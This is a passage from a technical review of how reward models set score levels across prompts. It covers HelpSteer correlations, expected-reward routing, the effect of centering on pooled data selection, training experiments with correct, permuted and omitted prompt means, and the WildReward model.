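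Under the real prompts, the six models' average scores correlated with average human ratings at 0.40 to 0.58 across HelpSteer prompts. Under the generic instruction, the correlations fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. The variance share barely reflects this loss of information, which is another reason not to treat it as a measure of quality.

Some of the agreement arises because the scorer and the annotators judged the same four responses. Scores for two of a prompt's responses had correlations of 0.22 to 0.31 with human ratings of the other two. Human ratings of the two pairs had a correlation of only 0.38, so the scores for one pair predicted the ratings of the other more than half as well as human ratings did.

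This didn't hold on a set of Reddit posts with several replies each, where the same split-half correlation between scores and votes was at most 0.09, compared with 0.54 between the two halves of the votes. Votes also depend on how many people saw the post, so the low correlation is only weak evidence that the scorers misjudged quality.

Landesberg's data are consistent with HelpSteer's. The published figures imply that the judge's average scores for each prompt correlated with the reference averages at about 0.53, about twice the within-prompt correlation of 0.27. But the judge was a prompted model, not a reward model trained on comparisons.

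### Predicting average reward from the prompt

If offsets were random, no one could predict a new prompt's average score. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) tested whether this score can be predicted, using 4,000 prompts, a quarter each from coding, mathematics, instruction following and general chat. Five language models wrote 32 responses to every prompt, and three Bradley-Terry reward models scored them. For each combination of language model and reward model, they fitted a linear model on half of the prompts to predict the average score from the prompt's embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that summarises its text. They then tested it on the other half.

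The table shows $R^2$, the fraction of the variance in average scores that the predictions explained. Each range covers the five language models.

| Reward model | All test prompts | Mathematics only | Chat only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant-RM | 0.46 to 0.59 | 0.19 to 0.34 | 0.39 to 0.49 |
| GRM-2B-RM | 0.29 to 0.45 | −0.21 to 0.18 | 0.24 to 0.30 |
| InternLM-RM | 0.22 to 0.44 | 0.02 to 0.12 | 0.15 to 0.25 |

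A negative value means that the predictions were less accurate than simply using the category's average score. Part of the overall result therefore comes from distinguishing mathematics from chat, although for most combinations the embedding also predicted differences within a category.

Hasanaliyev and colleagues call this predictability surprising and offer two explanations, both of which they describe as speculation. Reward models usually train on many prompts with only a few responses each, and using a single scale for all prompts may be the easiest way for a network to generalise from such data. Alternatively, some kinds of response, such as refusals, may lose comparisons on nearly every prompt, which would give different prompts a common low point. The shared parameters described earlier make the first explanation plausible, but no one has directly tested either.

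The result rules out purely random levels. It doesn't show that the levels are correct, because an offset equal to the prompt's length would be even easier to predict and would not measure quality. Average reward also includes the real quality of the answers, which may be predictable too.

The researchers then used the predictions for routing, which means choosing a language model for each incoming prompt. Their router picks the model with the highest value of

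$$\widehat{\mathrm{ER}}_i(x) - \lambda c_i,$$

where $\widehat{\mathrm{ER}}_i(x)$ is the predicted average reward of model $i$, $c_i$ is its cost, and $\lambda$ sets how many points of reward a unit of cost is worth. All the candidates answer the same prompt, so an offset raises every candidate's value equally and the choice stays the same.

Suppose the predictions for prompt B are 1.2 for a large model and 0.9 for a small one, and the cost terms are 0.5 and 0.1. Subtracting the cost terms gives net values of 0.7 and 0.8, so the router picks the small model. Adding 4 to both predictions raises the net values to 4.7 and 4.8, and the router still picks the small model.

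The predicted offset doesn't have to be accurate. The researchers used ridge regression, whose predictions are linear in the training targets. If the predictors for all the language models use the same training prompts and settings, an offset in the targets changes each model's prediction for a new prompt by the same amount, so any error in that amount cancels when the models are compared. The error would not cancel exactly if a developer later added a model and fitted its predictor on different prompts.

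Adding a constant for each prompt can change which model a cascade uses. A cascade tries a small, cheap model first and moves to a larger one if the answer isn't good enough. If it required a predicted reward of at least 1.0, it would send B to the large model under the original scores and to the small one after the shift.

In the routing tests, the method gave a better trade-off between reward and cost than routers that didn't use the prompt. For two of the three reward models, it also beat a router that was given each prompt's category and used the best model for that category. These results show that the predicted differences between language models are useful, but they provide no evidence about the offsets, because the offsets can't affect the results.

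### What centering does to pooled selection

Pooled selection depends on the level, so it is a more direct test. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski selected the top 30 percent of responses to the 378 HelpSteer prompts by raw score, then selected again after centering each prompt's scores on its twelve references. Centering keeps the order within each prompt, so any change in the average rating (on a 0 to 4 scale) had to come from changes in how many responses each prompt contributed.

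The researchers repeated the test on RoSE and IFEval. RoSE has 500 news articles with eight summaries each, and its measure is the share of a reference summary's facts that a summary includes. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, and its measure is the share of responses that follow all their instructions.

| Reward model | Replaced on HelpSteer | Rating, entering | Rating, leaving | Change, HelpSteer | Change, RoSE | Change, IFEval |
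|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 50% | 2.65 | 3.31 | −0.333 | −0.025 | −0.096 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 2.71 | 3.24 | −0.264 | −0.052 | −0.087 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 38% | 2.76 | 3.15 | −0.148 | −0.007 | −0.095 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 28% | 2.84 | 3.30 | −0.128 | +0.003 | −0.059 |
| URM-8B | 31% | 2.79 | 3.27 | −0.150 | −0.024 | −0.101 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 23% | 2.92 | 3.21 | −0.066 | −0.009 | −0.107 |

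Centering lowered the average helpfulness of the kept responses for all six models, and the confidence interval for each drop excluded zero. Random selection would give an average of 2.83. For Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B, the average fell from 3.27 to 2.94, which removed about three quarters of the raw scores' advantage over random selection. DPA-Mistral-7B lost about a seventh of its advantage.

The losses appeared whenever the researchers kept between 10 and 70 percent of the responses. Two language-model judges also selected worse responses after centering, by 0.098 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.215 points for Claude Haiku 5.5.

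Centering lowered the results of all six models on IFEval, where the outcome doesn't depend on a rater's leniency. Centering raised the result in only one case, ArmoRM-8B on RoSE, and that increase was smaller than the sampling error. Tulu-3-8B's small loss on RoSE was also within sampling error.

Compared with selection by raw scores, centered selection took 29 to 102 fewer of the 454 HelpSteer responses it kept from the third of prompts with the best-rated answers, and 28 to 91 more from the third with the worst. The raw scores had therefore favoured prompts whose answers people rated higher. The researchers also fitted a predictor that ranked only the prompts, ignoring differences between responses to the same prompt. The responses it kept had average ratings of 3.02 to 3.15, well above chance. For both Skywork models, these ratings were higher than those from selection by centered scores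 alone.

Subtracting only part of the reference average didn't help either. The researchers tried fractions from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and picked the best one on each half of the prompts. The best fraction was always 0, except for Tulu-3-8B on one half, where it was 0.1.

The experiment doesn't show which kind of training gives more informative levels, because which group lost more depends on the baseline. With the generated references as the baseline, the three models trained on comparisons (the top rows of the table) lost 0.15 to 0.33 points, while those trained on ratings lost 0.07 to 0.15. When the researchers instead subtracted the average of the other three rated responses, the comparison-trained models lost 0.14 to 0.15 and the rating-trained ones lost 0.19 to 0.21.

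The size of the loss also depends on other properties of the references. The generated references had median lengths of 145 and 169 words, against 60 for the rated responses, so their average score is an imperfect estimate of the general level of the scores it is used to correct. With six references from a third language model, Phi-3.5-mini, the losses ranged from 0.02 to 0.26, and the loss for DPA-Mistral-7B was no longer distinguishable from zero.

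Results on HelpSteer2 were less favourable to raw scores. Human ratings in this dataset have almost no component shared by both responses to a prompt. Subtracting the score of the other response lowered the average rating of the kept responses by only 0.03 and 0.01 for the two Skywork models, but by 0.13 to 0.24 for the other four. Over all responses, the subtraction slightly raised the correlation between scores and ratings for four of the six models. Whether a reward model's offset for each prompt helps therefore depends partly on whether the measure of quality also has a component shared by responses to the same prompt.

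### Training with correct, wrong and missing averages

Released reward models differ in many ways besides their offsets. For a cleaner comparison, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained their own, from Qwen3 language models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. All versions learned the rating differences within each prompt, and only the treatment of the average varied:

- Correct means: the average score for a prompt should match its average rating.
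- Permuted means: the average score should match the average rating of some other prompt, drawn at random.
- Omitted means: the loss ignores the average, so the offset is free, as it is under the Bradley-Terry loss.

In one experiment, the models trained on groups of four responses to 5,239 HelpSteer prompts and were tested on 1,123 other prompts. In a second, the models trained on 6,667 pairs from HelpSteer2 and selected from the 378 HelpSteer prompts used above, with a Bradley-Terry model as an additional baseline. The table gives averages over five random seeds for the larger models.

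| Training | Kept rating, groups | Pairs ordered correctly, groups | Kept rating, pairs | Pairs ordered correctly, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct means | 3.345 | 75.3% | 3.222 | 68.1% |
| Permuted means | 3.234 | 74.7% | 3.144 | 66.4% |
| Omitted means | 3.226 | 76.1% | 3.162 | 65.0% |
| Bradley-Terry | not run | not run | 3.042 | 66.8% |

In the grouped experiment, the model with omitted means ordered the most within-prompt pairs correctly, but raters graded the responses it selected 0.118 points lower than those selected by the model with correct means. The smaller models showed the same pattern, with a gap of 0.095 points. A developer who chose between these models by pairwise accuracy would have picked the wrong one for filtering data.

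The pair experiment is harder to interpret. The model with correct means also ordered more pairs correctly, so part of its advantage may come from better judgement within prompts. It beat the Bradley-Terry model by 0.180 points but the omitted-means model by only 0.060. Both of those models leave the offset free, so the larger gap must also reflect other differences. The Bradley-Terry model learned only which response won, not by how much, and used its own training settings. The permuted-means and omitted-means models used settings tuned for correct means, which may have put them at a slight disadvantage.

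The models learned useful levels even without any information about averages. Random selection in the grouped experiment would average 2.850, so the omitted-means model gained about three quarters as much over chance as the correct-means model did.

Some of that gain comes from good ordering within prompts, and centering gives an idea of how much comes from the level. Centering the scores of the pair-trained models lowered the kept rating by 0.141 for correct means and by 0.159 for omitted means (in a retrained copy). The kept rating fell by only 0.067 for permuted means, where training had pushed the level towards meaningless targets. This is the best evidence so far that a network can infer something about the quality of answers to different prompts from differences within prompts alone.

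However, the level a Bradley-Terry model infers for each prompt is not very stable. On HelpSteer, the between-prompt share of variance ranged from 56 to 81 percent across five models that differed only in their random seed, compared with 43 to 48 percent with correct prompt means. The ratings of the kept responses also varied more, from 2.97 to 3.11 compared with 3.20 to 3.26 with correct means. Pairwise accuracy differed between seeds too, so offsets don't explain all of this variation. But the variation fits the theory that the loss doesn't determine the level, which depends instead on chance and the network's inductive biases.

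It is also unclear whether better selection leads to better language models. As described earlier, judges couldn't tell apart the policies trained on raw-filtered and centered-filtered preference data. But both policies won only 50 to 51 percent of comparisons with the model they started from, so the training had too little visible effect to show whether the choice of data matters.

### A reward model built for comparison across prompts

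A developer who wants comparable scores can also train for them. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, used real conversations from WildChat. A language model read each user's next message and classified it as a sign of rejection, correction, engagement or satisfaction with the previous response, which gave 186,000 labelled responses. WildReward learns the probability that the label $y$ exceeds each level $k$, and its score is the expected label,

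$$R = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{3} P(y > k).$$

As with absolute ratings, labels on single responses help to fix the offsets.

The test used 948 held-out responses that users had received either well or badly. The measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen well-received response outscores a randomly chosen badly received one. Most such pairs come from different prompts, so offsets can change the AUC. If users had liked a1 and b1 and disliked the other four responses in the example, the original model would have an AUC of 1.00 and the shifted model 0.75.

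WildReward had a clearly higher AUC than the conventional reward models in the comparison, which Peng and colleagues attribute to its training on one global scale. But the test labels came from the same procedure as WildReward's training labels, which gave it an advantage unrelated to offsets. A scorer could also do well by learning which kinds of request lead users to complain. Since poor judgement of individual responses can also lower AUC, the test doesn't show how much of the other models' deficit came from their prompt levels.

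The advantage disappeared on different data. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used the larger version of WildReward to select HelpSteer responses, the selected responses averaged 3.24, within the other six models' range of 3.20 to 3.33. Centering lowered the WildReward average by 0.165.

Labels on single responses fix the level of the scores, but that level may be wrong because the labels also carry the labellers' biases. Users often react badly when a model correctly refuses a request, and Peng and colleagues found and corrected 572 such cases. The smaller WildReward model scored the proper refusal higher in 90.4 percent of test cases with these corrections, but in only 28.5 percent without them.

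### Whether to remove offsets or validate them

One view is that developers should remove offsets because they are unwarranted. The comparisons provide no support for the particular offsets a network produces, and another random seed may produce different ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the Bradley-Terry model as a local approximation to a complex feedback process, which gives little reason to trust its scores beyond the comparisons it was fitted to. Offsets can also follow irrelevant features, as the earlier check on prompt length suggested. Removing the offset does not affect best-of-n or training with RLOO.

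The other view is that offsets are informative and developers should validate them for each use. The training data don't guarantee that offsets are informative, but the same is true of much that networks learn. On HelpSteer and IFEval, removing the offsets made the selected data worse for every model in the main comparison. Centering scores before filtering also assumes that the reference answers to all prompts are equally good.

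These views share an account of what comparisons identify but recommend different defaults. For pooled selection, the experiments support keeping raw scores rather than centering them by default. They don't show that raw scores can be trusted on new data, because the main results rest on 378 prompts with one rating per response, the prompt levels were almost unrelated to votes on Reddit, and a threshold set on HelpSteer often kept a very different share of HelpSteer2.

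Validation can require fairly few ratings, because people need to rate only a sample of the responses on which the two rules disagree. This follows from the identity given earlier for comparing two selections. On HelpSteer, the responses that centering brought in were rated 0.29 to 0.66 points lower than those it removed. The variance of a single HelpSteer rating is about 0.85, so rating 170 responses from each group, all from different prompts, would estimate the gap with a standard error of about 0.1.

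The check requires raters to judge all the responses on one scale, preferably without seeing several answers to the same prompt together. If they grade each answer relative to the others for its prompt, their ratings won't reflect differences between prompts, and the check will favour centering even when some prompts received better answers.
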